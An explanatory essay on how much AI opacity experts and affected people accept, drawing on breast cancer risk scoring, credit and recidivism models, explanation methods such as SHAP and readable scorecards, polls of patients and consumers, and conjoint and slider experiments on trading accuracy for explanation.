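# When experts and affected people disagree about how much AI opacity is acceptable

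## What opacity means and who is asked to accept it

An AI system is opaque to someone who cannot know or understand the reasons for its decisions. Researchers commonly call such a system a black box. Hospitals, lenders and courts use opaque systems to estimate who will fall ill, default on a loan or commit another offence. The engineers who build these systems, the professionals who work with them and the people they affect often disagree about how much opacity to accept.

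Breast cancer screening offers a current example. In May 2025 the US medical-device regulator, the FDA (2025), authorised Allix5, a program from the company Clairity that analyses an ordinary screening mammogram and returns one number, the probability that the woman will be diagnosed with breast cancer within five years. The program, now called Clairity Breast, uses only the mammogram, and the first clinical patient received a score in February 2026 (Imaging Technology News, 2026). The score can change a woman's care. 2026 guidelines from a US network of cancer centres classify an AI-based five-year risk of 1.7% or more as increased risk and link it to extra imaging and preventive measures, according to AuntMinnie's *NCCN updates breast cancer screening guidelines*, a trade report that relays the company's account.

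Suppose a healthy woman of 45 has a clear mammogram and a score of 2.4%. Her doctor recommends an additional scan. She asks what in the image put her score over the threshold, and the doctor cannot tell her.

The doctor has a good case for going ahead. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* describes a comparison in which Mirai, an older research model of the same general kind, reached a five-year AUC of 0.67, against 0.61 for Tyrer-Cuzick, a conventional risk model. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen woman who later develops cancer than to one who does not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Are better AI algorithms for breast cancer detection also better at predicting* calls Mirai largely a black box and says the reason for its good performance is unclear. Still, a doctor with a thousand patients will rank their risk better with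 Mirai than with Tyrer-Cuzick.

The patient has good reason to hesitate. A model that orders two pairs in three correctly could easily be wrong about her, and she is the one who would undergo the scan. The FDA's order lists falsely high scores, falsely low scores and inconsistent results from different imaging equipment as risks of such devices. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* warns that performance varies between subgroups of women. Without reasons for her score, she cannot tell whether any of these problems affect it. The FDA requires the company to test accuracy on representative patients, report results by subgroup and monitor the device after sale, but its list of controls does not require the company to explain individual scores.

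### Secrecy, training and complexity

A system can be opaque because its owner keeps it secret. The standard example is COMPAS, a score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Its vendor treats the formula as a trade secret, but Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concluded from the documentation that people could understand the model if the vendor published it. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) deliberately develops simple credit models whose workings a lender can keep secret.

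Opacity can also depend on who is reading. In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, David Broniatowski (2021) imagines a landlord's algorithm that rejects a rental applicant. The algorithm is a logistic regression, an equation that multiplies each detail of the application by a weight and adds up the results. An analyst who sees the weights may notice that the missing rental history counted most against the applicant, but the applicant would see only figures. A plain statement that she has no rental history and needs to build one would help her.

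A system can also be opaque because it is too complex for anyone to understand, including its builders. A deep neural network passes its input through many layers of calculation, and a person can see every number in it without learning why it gave a patient a particular score. Rudin describes a research team that found its network for reading X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which identifies the type of X-ray machine and has no medical content. The largest AI systems now in use have the same problem.

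Each source of opacity needs its own remedy. Publishing the program ends secrecy, and someone who can explain it clearly can make up for a lack of training. Neither helps the woman with the mammogram much, because her doctor still couldn't answer her question even if Clairity gave him the entire program.

### Readable models and post hoc explanations

Developers who want to give reasons for an AI system's outputs can either build a model that people can understand directly or build a black box and explain its outputs afterwards.

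A model that people can read needs no separate explanation. Rudin reproduces a scorecard for the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. A person gets one point for two or more prior arrests, another for five or more, one for a prior arrest under a local ordinance and one for being 18 to 24 at release. Being 40 or older takes a point away. A total of 0 corresponds to a risk of 26.9%, 1 to 50.0% and 2 to 73.1%. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2. He can do the sum himself, see that he would have scored 1 at 30, and object if one of the arrests belongs to somebody else. An algorithm chose the items and the points from data, though the scorecard looks handmade. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) lists health records and credit risk among the usual applications of such scorecards.

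A post hoc explanation comes from a second method that works on the black box from outside. SHAP, one of the most common, lists the factors that weighed most in a decision. For a refused loan, the list might put existing debt first and income second. Using arithmetic from game theory, SHAP measures how much the prediction changes when a factor joins those already in play, and averages that change over every order in which the factors could join. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk of default with no information about the applicant, 26% with income alone, 30% with debt alone and 40% with both. Income adds 6 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its share is 8. Debt adds 10 or 14, so its share is 12. The shares sum to the 20 points between the starting prediction and the final one. The applicant learns that debt counted for more, but not that debt and income together raised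 her predicted risk by 4 points more than the sum of their separate effects, because the averaging splits those points between them.

Rudin objects to such explanations partly on logical grounds. An explanation that always matched the black box would make the black box unnecessary, so any real explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the person who receives it cannot know whether her case is one of them. An explanation may also match the black box's output while using different variables. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not depend on race, beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history.

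Researchers can measure how much of a model these explanations convey. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) turned explanations back into predictors and compared them with the original black boxes on 13 real datasets. Even after refitting, the SHAP version reproduced about 82% of the variation in the black boxes' outputs, and LIME, another popular method, about 76%. In *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026) cite earlier findings that small changes in the data or the sampling can also alter an explanation materially, which matters when a lender has to tell an applicant why it refused her.

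*How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) observes that readable models such as rule lists, decision trees and additive models all become harder to follow as they grow. An additive model learns a separate curve for each factor and adds the curves together, so a reader can inspect each curve separately. Some versions also include terms for pairs of factors. Schwartz, Wang and Fang fitted one of these to US loan data in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), and a pair term implied that people with high salaries and small loans were more likely to default than people with low salaries and large loans. They could at least see this odd result in the model, and leaving out all the pair terms barely reduced its accuracy.

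### The accuracy–explainability trade-off

Rudin calls it a myth that making a model explainable must reduce its accuracy, though many developers believe it does. Her claim is strongest for tabular data, where each column has a clear meaning, such as age, income or number of arrests. On records from Broward County, Florida, three rules about age, sex and prior offences produced error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which takes in more than 130 factors. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest and instructed entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered a readable additive model and won a prize, and she reports that readable and black-box models performed equally well on FICO's data.

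She also offers a reason to expect such results. Many different models usually fit a finite set of records about equally well, and the more such models there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple enough to read. This is a reason to look for a simple model, though Rudin admits that finding one can be hard. The COMPAS comparison is weaker evidence than it seems because, as she notes, experts designed COMPAS by hand. Matching COMPAS therefore reveals little about how well a modern learning algorithm could do with the same records, although she cites other recidivism studies in which readable and standard machine-learning models performed about equally well.

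Recent measurements partly support her. The table adds a medical task from *Detecting Structural Heart Disease from Electrocardiograms via a Generalized Additive Model* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The task is to detect damage to the heart's valves, muscle or chambers from recordings of its electrical activity (ECGs). All figures are AUC.

| Task | Readable models | Black box | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
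| Average of 13 tabular datasets | 0.900 additive; 0.883 linear | 0.917 | Selbæk and Hammer |
| Loan default, US (Lending Club) | 0.674 additive; 0.665 logistic regression | 0.669 | Schwartz and colleagues |
| Credit default, Taiwan | 0.719 logistic regression | 0.775 | Kanziga and colleagues |
| Heart disease from ECGs | 0.828 additive, with inputs from a neural network; 0.748 logistic regression on seven clinical variables | 0.820 | Zhou and colleagues |

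In credit, the black box's advantage ranges from slightly below zero to more than five points, depending heavily on which readable model it is compared with. The Taiwan comparison uses logistic regression, which gives each factor a fixed weight, and an additive model might have closed part of the gap. The Lending Club comparison may favor the readable models, since Schwartz and colleagues did not tune their models extensively. Selbæk and Hammer think their own results lean against Rudin, because the black boxes were more accurate and SHAP explanations conveyed nearly as much about the outcome as the additive model did. They add that their results cannot answer questions about auditing and contesting decisions. Their gap of 0.017 means that the black box orders about 17 more pairs per thousand correctly, which a bank with a million customers would notice but a single applicant probably would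 not.

The heart result is only a partial win for readability, because most of the additive model's inputs come from a neural network. The model combines seven clinical variables with 71 probabilities that the network produces for ordinary ECG diagnoses, such as atrial fibrillation. A cardiologist can see how much the probability of atrial fibrillation raised the score and can check the tracing for it, but she cannot see how the network calculated that probability. The fully readable alternative scores 0.748, about seven points below the black box, partly because it had no access to the ECG recording.

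Ten seconds of a standard ECG contain 30,000 values, none of which means anything by itself. The same is true of the pixels in a mammogram and, to a large degree, the words in a text. Deep learning has its real advantage on this kind of data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that additive models stay competitive on tables but lose accuracy where complicated interactions dominate. Rudin accepts that deep learning has improved image recognition, but points to networks that classify a picture by matching its parts to parts of known examples, such as the head or throat of a particular sparrow. These networks have come close to the accuracy of the ones they derive from. The trade-off between accuracy and interpretability may not exist at all for a defendant whose record consists of an age and a list of arrests, but it probably does for a woman having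 a mammogram.

### Experts, affected people and the public

"Experts" here include at least three groups. Developers build the systems and want to know how they work so that they can find faults. Professionals such as doctors, loan officers and judges use the output, and Broniatowski argues that explaining the mechanism tends to confuse those who know their own field but not machine learning. In his example of a program that advises against antibiotics, a developer can use the list of weights behind the advice, but it is more useful to tell a doctor that the drug would almost certainly not help, could cause side effects and would add to antibiotic resistance. Regulators set rules for whole populations, and their requirements differ. The FDA wanted proof of performance from Clairity, while US credit rules make a lender disclose the principal reasons for a refusal.

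Affected people are those a system makes decisions about, such as patients, loan applicants and defendants. They are easy to confuse with the general public, who make up most survey samples and usually have no decision pending. A survey respondent considering a risk score for defendants may imagine being the victim of a released offender as readily as being the defendant.

Opacity may also fall unevenly among affected people. Kanziga and colleagues built a hybrid model that starts from a readable score and adds an opaque correction, then applied it to survey data from four East African countries. The share of people for whom the correction weighed heavily was 18 percentage points higher among rural respondents than urban ones, and 32 points higher among people with at most primary schooling than among those with more. The model predicted who held a bank account, as a stand-in for lending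 decisions. Some of the difference may come from the formula for the opaque share, which tends to rate people with a low predicted chance of having an account as more opaque. Even so, a national average of opinion would hide the views of those who get the least readable decisions.

Even with identical information, these groups could disagree because errors affect them differently. Rudin contrasts a prisoner who serves extra years because of a mistake in a complicated score with the company that sold the score and loses nothing. She calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of COMPAS's 130-odd entries, more than half of all forms will contain an error. The vendor can tolerate such errors as part of an overall accuracy figure, but a single error may decide whether a defendant gets bail. He can catch it only if he can see what went into the score and how it counted.

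Professionals have other worries. A doctor may be liable for harm that follows from a score she accepted or overrode. A loan officer has to give some explanation to the applicant he refuses, and a judge has to give reasons that a higher court can review. A plausible list of factors may be enough for them to get through that explanation, but a person who wants to overturn the decision needs the list to be accurate.

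These pressures can make affected people either more or less tolerant of opacity than experts. A patient may accept more opacity than her doctor because she stands to benefit from a more accurate prediction and doesn't have to justify relying on it, as the doctor does. A defendant with a wrongly high score, however, gains nothing from the system being accurate on average.

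## What affected people say when asked directly

Since 2023, pollsters have asked more than 30,000 patients, bank customers and other adults what they want when an AI system helps make decisions about them. Large majorities want to know that a system is involved, to get reasons for its decisions and to have a person make the final decision. Hardly any of the questions mention what people might have to give up to get these things, and only the wish for reasons is directly about opacity.

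### Being told about the system

Between 22 and 28 June 2026, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked 3,488 American adults how important it is that a doctor or other healthcare provider tells them about using AI in their care. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 72% called this extremely or very important, 16% somewhat important and 7% not too or not at all important. Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) shows that 44% chose "extremely important", with a margin of error of 1.8 points for the whole sample. The share answering extremely or very important varied little between groups, from 62% among English-speaking Asian adults to 76% among people aged 65 and over, according to Pew's *Most Americans across demographic groups say it is highly important*.

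Half of the sample also saw a list of six tasks and said whether a provider should tell them if AI performs each one. The share who said yes was 81% for making a diagnosis, 81% for analysing scans, 80% for explaining lab results, 72% for taking notes during an appointment, 64% for ordering prescription refills and 56% for scheduling appointments.

Most people want to be told even when a program only schedules their appointments, which involves no medical judgement that anyone would need to explain. Much of the 81% may therefore reflect a general wish to know where AI is in use, or worries about privacy, more than a wish to know why a model read a scan as it did. If a doctor tells the woman with the mammogram that a program produced her score, but doesn't explain the score, she has still been told everything the Pew question covers.

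People want the same notice from companies. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, commissioned interviews with a nationally representative sample of 4,073 adults between 12 September and 16 October 2025. In its *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), 74% strongly agreed that they want companies to tell them if AI plays a part in the financial services they use, and another 18% somewhat agreed. Rutgers University researchers surveyed 5,154 US adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026. In their report, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 76% want companies to disclose when AI makes decisions about customers, and fewer than 6% disagree. The results for employers and schools are almost identical. Rutgers drew its respondents from an online market-research pool and weighted them to match the population, so its percentages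 are less reliable than those from Pew or Consumer Reports, but the three organisations' results agree closely.

### Getting the reasons

Consumer Reports also asked respondents to imagine that a lender had refused them a loan, and what they would want to know about the refusal. They answered once assuming the lender had used AI and once assuming that people alone had decided, and could choose as many items as they liked each time.

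| Wanted in the explanation | AI used | People only |
|---|---|---|
| All factors and how much each mattered | 63% | 61% |
| A more specific reason, such as three late payments | 49% | 50% |
| What to do differently next time | 48% | 50% |
| Why each factor counts as a risk | 43% | 39% |
| The specific data or rules | 42% | 39% |
| A basic reason, such as too much existing debt | 35% | 37% |
| Only the decision | 5% | 6% |

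The two columns never differ by more than four points. People who imagine being refused want a detailed explanation, whether the refusal comes from a loan officer or an AI system. Each respondent answered both versions one after the other, so some may have repeated their first answer to be consistent. Even so, these results give little sign that people demand much more explanation from an AI system than from a loan officer.

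The most popular item is also the hardest for a lender using a black-box model to provide, because a SHAP list only approximates how the model produced its decision. About half of the respondents wanted a specific reason or advice for next time, and a lender can often give either in a sentence.

British evidence on credit is much thinner. *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK* (Lui, Lamb and Durodola, 2025) surveyed only 62 members of the public, recruited by email and social media. All but one of those who answered (98.4%) said customers are entitled to an explanation when a bank refuses them a loan. People who answer a survey on AI and credit probably care about the subject more than most, so this figure doesn't reliably estimate national opinion. The answers about what an explanation should contain are more useful. Most respondents wanted a full list of the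 criteria (83.3%) and a list of the bank's concerns (81.7%), but only 43.3% wanted to know what role AI had played. As in the American survey, people were mainly interested in why the bank had said no.

The largest survey of patients, *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), collected questionnaires from 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries between February and November 2023. About half came from radiology departments, where patients are especially likely to encounter AI. One question asked patients to choose between two versions of an AI that makes a diagnosis. One version had "a high degree of accuracy" and a clearly comprehensible decision path, while the other had "a higher accuracy" but a path that is not comprehensible. Patients preferred the comprehensible version by 70.2% to 29.8%.

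Unlike the questions about disclosure, this one mentions a loss of accuracy, but it doesn't give the size. Busch and colleagues call the loss slight when they discuss the result, but the question did not. One patient could have imagined an extra mistake in every thousand diagnoses, and another an extra mistake in every ten. The wording also makes the comprehensible option sound safe, since it describes that option as highly accurate too. Between 80% and 81% of patients in North and South America chose it, compared with 68% in Europe and 63% in Asia.

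In an earlier US study, which Busch and colleagues cite for comparison, only 42% of respondents said they would be uncomfortable with a highly accurate AI diagnosis that came without an explanation. This is compatible with the international result, because a patient can prefer an explained diagnosis and still be comfortable with an unexplained one. But a hospital could quote the US figure to justify a black box, and its critics could respond with the international one.

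### Having a person decide

Most people surveyed want a human involved when AI is used in diagnosis. When Busch and colleagues asked patients to assume that AI and doctors are about equally accurate, 72.9% wanted them to diagnose together, with the doctor making the final decision. Only 4.4% wanted AI to diagnose alone, and 6.6% wanted no AI. This preference does not appear to change much when AI is more accurate. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a US survey published in March, 81% wanted AI and a human to read medical scans together even if AI proved more accurate. Another 14% wanted a human alone, and 3% wanted AI alone.

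Pew's June survey also found that 60% of respondents were uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who were comfortable (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*). Of the tasks Pew listed, deciding health insurance claims was the one for which the fewest people would accept AI, even with human review. An insurance claim resembles a loan application more than a diagnosis because the organisation running the system may save money by refusing. The result fits the idea that people are less tolerant when a decision can go against them.

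In lending, Consumer Reports found that 20% of respondents would be at least somewhat comfortable with AI that approves or denies mortgage applications, while 46% would be very uncomfortable. Rutgers asked about parole, hiring, loans, college admission and priority for a medical procedure. In each case, fewer than one American in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision, and 45% to 54% would not allow AI at all. For parole decisions, 26% would let it assist, compared with 34% for hiring. According to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support* (2026), more than 73% of the 2,122 US adults in a Johns Hopkins University poll want a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, court, schools and benefits offices. Supporters of both parties wanted this, as did the people who view AI most positively.

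Having a human make the decision does not remove opacity. A judge who consults a COMPAS risk score still makes the decision, which meets the demand for a human in charge, but the score remains opaque. Some respondents may want a human because they expect a human to give reasons. Others may want someone who can make an exception or take the blame, and the polls don't separate these motives.

Consumer Reports once included human control and explanation in the same question. The question listed eleven things that might make people more comfortable with AI agents, programs that would manage a customer's money without asking for approval each time. The most popular was being able to speak to a human at any time to override or stop the agent, with 47%. A clear explanation of why the agent had made a decision came seventh, with 38%.

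### How many respondents had faced the decision

Busch and colleagues surveyed people in hospital departments, though not necessarily people about whom an AI had made a diagnosis. Pew Research Center sampled the whole adult population. Nearly all of its respondents will be patients at some point, but only 16% said that a provider had ever used AI in their care, and 46% weren't sure. Pew asked the 607 people in that 16% how well they understood how AI had been used. Of these, 22% said extremely or very well, 44% somewhat well, and 32% not too well or not at all well. This is the closest the survey comes to measuring opacity as patients experience it, but it doesn't show whether the 32% mind their lack of understanding.

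For credit, the nearest thing to a sample of affected people is the 16% of Consumer Reports respondents who said they had encountered an automated credit decision. Of these, 37% felt positive about the experience, 34% felt negative and 29% had no opinion. The 37% is higher than the 20% who were comfortable with AI deciding mortgages, but this doesn't show that experience makes people more tolerant, because the two questions concern different things. An automated credit decision may be about a credit card, with much less at stake than a mortgage, and people can feel positive about an outcome without having been comfortable with the method beforehand. Approved applicants also had an obvious reason to be pleased and rarely mind the lack of an explanation, and the published figures do not separate them from applicants who were turned down. Those who were turned down have the most use for an explanation,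 and they could make up a large part of the 34%.

The criminal justice figures are even less direct evidence of affected people's views. Rutgers and Johns Hopkins polled the general public, and neither published result separates people who have been defendants or prisoners from everyone else. The finding that 26% would let AI assist with parole is therefore evidence of what voters might support, not of what people awaiting a parole decision think.

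Only the hospital survey allows a comparison of people who are more and less likely to depend on the system. Among patients who rated their own health as very poor, 56% had a negative view of AI in medicine, compared with 7% of those in very good health. The very poor health group contained only 199 people, about two-thirds of them in hospitals in the Global South, so regional differences could explain part of the gap. But after Busch and colleagues adjusted for differences between hospitals, the odds of a more favourable answer in the sickest group were still only about a seventh of those in the healthiest. They suggest that people grow more cautious as AI becomes more likely to play a part in their own care, and also mention depression and bad experiences of treatment as possible causes.

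The preference for a comprehensible diagnosis, however, hardly varied with health or knowledge of AI, although 83% of the patients who called themselves AI experts had a positive view of AI in medicine, compared with 38% of those who had never heard of AI. General wariness of AI and the wish for an explanation thus seem to be separate attitudes, since illness and expertise go with large differences in the first and almost none in the second. If that held outside hospitals, a survey that measures only trust in AI or comfort with it would be a poor measure of how much opacity people accept.

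### What happens when explanation has to compete

Even someone who would never read an explanation has reason to want one if they don't have to give up anything for it. High support in a survey that doesn't present a tradeoff may therefore reflect either a strong need or a mild preference. Questions that limit the number of choices or include a competing interest give some idea of which it is.

The FCA's *AI Consumer Research* reports an online survey of 5,026 bank customers that Yonder carried out for the UK's financial regulator in April 2026. Respondents rated their concern about twelve possible effects of AI in financial services on a seven-point scale. A majority, 55%, were highly concerned that AI would make it harder to understand how decisions about their finances are made, but this ranked eleventh of the twelve concerns. Misuse of personal or financial data ranked first, at 68%,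 and 62% were highly concerned about mistakes that would cost them money.

Yonder then asked people to choose up to three things that would make them more likely to use AI for managing money. Of those asked, 32% chose clear rules protecting them if something went wrong, 30% chose a proven record of accuracy, and 21% chose a clear understanding of how the AI makes decisions and what it does with their data. Some of that 21% were presumably thinking mainly of the data. The questions were about AI tools that customers choose to use, and someone who has been refused by a lender might rank an explanation much higher.

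American consumers ranked the risks in a similar order when Consumer Reports let them choose up to three of the biggest risks of AI in financial services. Errors came first (45%), job losses second (41%), and decisions that are difficult to understand or challenge fifth (28%). The fifth item combines a lack of reasons with a lack of ways to appeal.

Support fell most sharply in a very small group, the 37 bank employees whom Lui and colleagues also surveyed. Of these, 86.5% (32 people) agreed that customers should have a mandatory right to an explanation when an automated process rejects their application, but only 51.3% (19 people) said that right should take precedence over the bank's need to protect its trade secrets. Bank employees have a stake in their employers' secrets, so members of the public might not give way as readily on that point. Patients and borrowers would more often have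 to weigh an explanation against accuracy, and neither a ranking of worries nor a choice of three items measures how many correct diagnoses or fair loan decisions people would give up for an explanation.

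## Experiments that make people choose between accuracy and explanation

Several research teams have run experiments in which people can get an explanation only by giving up some accuracy. Two of these seem to contradict each other. Americans who moved a slider between accuracy and explainability preferred accuracy on average, while Danes who chose between hospital AI systems gave explanation about four times the weight of performance. Much of the difference comes from the options the researchers offered.

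### Sliders and conjoint experiments

A trade-off slider is an on-screen line with an accurate but unexplained AI system at one end and an understandable but less accurate one at the other. Participants move a marker to the mix they prefer, and the researchers average the positions.

The average marker position depends heavily on which two systems are at the ends of the scale. Suppose a borrower would accept up to five extra errors per hundred decisions in return for a full explanation. If the explained system makes five extra errors per hundred, she will move the marker all the way to that end. If that system is always wrong, she will barely move the marker from the accurate end, even though her preferences are the same.

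In a conjoint experiment, people choose between systems described by the same list of features, each set to one of a few levels. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), respondents take the role of applicants and make eight choices between pairs of hiring systems. Six features describe each system, including who decides, how many qualified applicants it wrongly rejects and whether it gives an explanation. In one pair, the first system lets an AI decide alone and wrongly rejects about 10% of qualified applicants, while the second has a human decide with advice from an AI but wrongly rejects about 30%. Because the levels vary at random, the researchers can work out how much each feature influenced people's choices without asking about it separately.

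Researchers report the results of these experiments in one of two forms. A part-worth utility is a number for how much one level of a feature contributes to a system's appeal, and people are more likely to choose a system whose part-worths add up to a higher total. An average marginal component effect is the change in the chance of choosing a system when one level of a feature replaces another, averaged over all the other features. Both measures compare only the levels the researchers included, so neither can show how people would react to any other level.

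### The American and British slider studies

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and the UK. Five of the studies asked about explainability without requiring participants to give up anything for it.

In study 1A, 170 Americans each considered 20 real uses of AI and rated how important it was that the AI be explainable "even if it performs accurately", from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important). The median rating was 4 overall, 5 for parole reviews, 3 for political news reporting and 2 for organising pictures. Half of the participants read that the AI made recommendations to a person, and half that it decided on a person's behalf. Ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups, which suggests that the demand for an explanation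 is separate from the demand for a human in charge.

Two of the researchers then sorted the uses by how high the stakes were and whether the AI allocated something scarce, such as jobs or medical treatment. Ratings were higher for high-stakes uses and for uses that involved scarcity. Studies 1B and 1C repeated the test with representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons, replaced "explainable" with "understandable", and used nine outside raters to sort the uses. Ratings averaged 3.70 in the American sample and 3.68 in the British one. In both countries, high-stakes uses scored about 1.5 points more than low-stakes ones, and scarcity added just under 0.6 points.

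The earlier studies could not separate the effects of scarcity and high stakes, because almost every use of AI that involved scarcity also had high stakes. Study 2 separated them with 84 Americans and five scenarios: allocating vaccines, sending first responders after a hurricane, reviewing insurance claims, hiring, and choosing which standby passengers may board a flight. Each scenario had four versions. In the vaccine scenario, for example, the flu was either mild or deadly and the vaccine either plentiful or scarce. High stakes raised the importance of explainability by 0.85 points and scarcity raised it by 0.49, and neither effect depended on the other.

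In Study 3A, a representative sample of 261 Americans rated how important explainability was for AI models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. The ratings fell slightly as accuracy rose, but the average was at least 3.72 at every level. People wanted explanations from both more and less accurate models, as long as they didn't have to give up accuracy to get them.

Studies 3B and 3C introduced a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Participants read that an AI would ideally have both, but that in practice more of one often means less of the other. They then set a slider for each of the five scenarios, where 0 was the midpoint and negative numbers favoured accuracy. In study 3B, 112 Americans saw all four versions of every scenario, and their average position was −0.36. In study 3C, 1,344 Americans each saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity, and the average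 was −0.32.

High stakes and scarcity moved people further towards accuracy, although the same conditions had made them rate explainability as more important in study 2. These results are compatible because someone facing a deadly flu has more reason to want both an explanation and the right decision, but she has to prioritize one over the other when using the slider.

The effects in study 3C were very small, however. Nussberger and colleagues report a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the answers) of 0.06 for stakes and 0.03 for scarcity, where 0.2 is conventionally considered small. The margin of error for scarcity includes zero. The raw differences of 0.28 and 0.15 points suggest somewhat larger effects. The published test results imply that answers had a standard deviation of about 1.4, which would put the effects nearer 0.2 and 0.1. Even at 0.2,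 a randomly chosen high-stakes answer would favour accuracy more than a low-stakes answer only about 56% of the time. In a further experiment that never mentioned that stakes and scarcity could vary, the effect of scarcity was no longer statistically significant.

The overall preference for accuracy was also modest. The average of −0.32 was about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many participants probably leaned towards explainability. This is surprising because one end of the slider was an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable", and the other was an AI that was "completely explainable" but "not at all accurate", which no hospital or bank would consider buying. Because the slider runs down to zero accuracy, it can hardly measure the small gap that usually separates black boxes from readable models for credit. A borrower who would accept five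 extra errors per hundred decisions for an explanation would count as strongly preferring accuracy.

Nussberger and colleagues also acknowledge that they defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it more attractive. Studies 3B and 3C are therefore good evidence that people will not accept a useless AI just because they can understand it. They provide little evidence about whether people would give up two or three points of accuracy for an explanation.

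### The Danish conjoint

In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,027 Danish adults, a sample designed to be representative of the population. They used two focus groups to help choose six features of AI systems. Each respondent completed 12 tasks, and in each task chose one of three AI systems or "None of these". The researchers asked respondents to imagine that a hospital would use the system to diagnose them or suggest a treatment.

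| Feature | Levels and their part-worths | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the decision | Physician 1.900; AI system −1.900 | 46.8% |
| Explanation | As explainable as a physician's decision 1.106; less explainable −0.270; none −0.836 | 27.3% |
| Tested for discrimination | Yes 0.602; no −0.602 | 14.8% |
| Performance | Significantly better than a physician 0.267; somewhat better 0.052; equally good −0.319 | 6.6% |
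| Type of decision | Diagnosis 0.123; treatment planning −0.123 | 3.0% |
| Severity of disease | Less severe only 0.060; less and very severe 0.060 below zero | 1.5% |

Adding the part-worths for explanation and performance shows how people trade one against the other. A system that explains its decisions as well as a doctor but performs only as well as one scores 1.106 − 0.319 = 0.787. A system that performs significantly better than a doctor but gives no explanation scores −0.836 + 0.267 = −0.569, which is 1.356 lower.

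A logit model, the standard tool for such choices, converts a gap into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−gap). The result here is 0.795, so about 80% of people would choose the explained system. This assumes that the two systems are otherwise the same, that the part-worths are on the scale the formula requires, and that an explanation is worth the same however well the system performs. It also assumes that everyone has average preferences, and the variation in people's actual preferences usually brings such percentages closer to 50%. The Danes always had three systems to choose from and could reject them all, so the 80% is a rough guide to the size of the gap, not a forecast.

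Most of the value of an explanation came from making it as good as a doctor's. Moving from no explanation to a limited one added 0.566, about as much as moving from the lowest to the highest performance on offer (0.586). Moving from a limited explanation to one that matched a doctor's added another 1.376. If patients considered a SHAP list more limited than an explanation from their doctor, adding such a list to a black box would provide less than a third of the value of an explanation that matched a doctor's. However, Ploug and colleagues did not describe what any of the explanations would contain, so respondents had to imagine it.

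Responsibility mattered even more. On average, the Danes would have given up both the explanation and the better performance to keep a doctor responsible. On these three features, an unexplained system that was only as good as a doctor but left a doctor responsible scores 0.745, while a significantly better and fully explained system that was itself responsible for the decision scores −0.527.

The published weights match what one gets by dividing the part-worth of each feature's best level by the sum of the part-worths of all the best levels. Analysts normally use the difference in part-worth between a feature's best and worst levels instead, which gives explanation 24.6% and performance 7.4%. The order stays the same, and explanation is still more than three times as important as performance.

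### How the options shape the result

Every system in the Danish survey was at least as good as a doctor, so choosing the lowest-performing one could not harm respondents compared with ordinary care. But they could end up with no explanation at all. The survey therefore offered a narrow range of performance and a wide range of explanation, and a feature's weight in a conjoint experiment grows with the range of its levels.

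Suppose the survey had also included a system much worse than a doctor, and the Danes had placed it two points below the one that was as good as a doctor. The usual formula would then give performance 26% of the weight and explanation 20%, reversing their order even though nobody's preferences had changed.

Ploug and colleagues recognise that including systems that perform worse than doctors would probably have given performance more weight. They left them out because doctors would resist such systems and the law in some countries might forbid them. This choice is reasonable for a hospital comparing approved products, but less suitable where the black box matches doctors and the readable alternative does not, which could happen with ECGs or mammograms.

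A newer US experiment shows that the missing part of the range matters a great deal. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies, and visiting a booth that photographs it so an AI can give a first diagnosis. Respondents saw six pairs of visits and chose one from each pair. The visits differed in how well the AI performed, whether a clinician was present, what data the AI had learned from and who had approved or certified it, but not in whether the AI's diagnosis was explained.

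The AI's performance had the largest effect. Compared with an AI that was worse than a general practitioner, one that matched a general practitioner raised the chance of choosing a visit by 19.1 percentage points, one that matched a specialist by 24.8, and one that was better than a specialist by 32.5. A clinician's presence raised the chance by 18.4 points, and FDA approval raised it by 11.1.

More than half of the effect of performance thus came from reaching the level of a general practitioner, the part of the scale that the Danish survey left out. Going from there to better than a specialist added only 13.4 points, less than the presence of a clinician did. If Bracic and colleagues had offered only systems at least as good as a general practitioner, and the other effects had stayed the same, the clinician would have had the largest effect, followed by performance, and their result would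 have looked much more like the Danish one.

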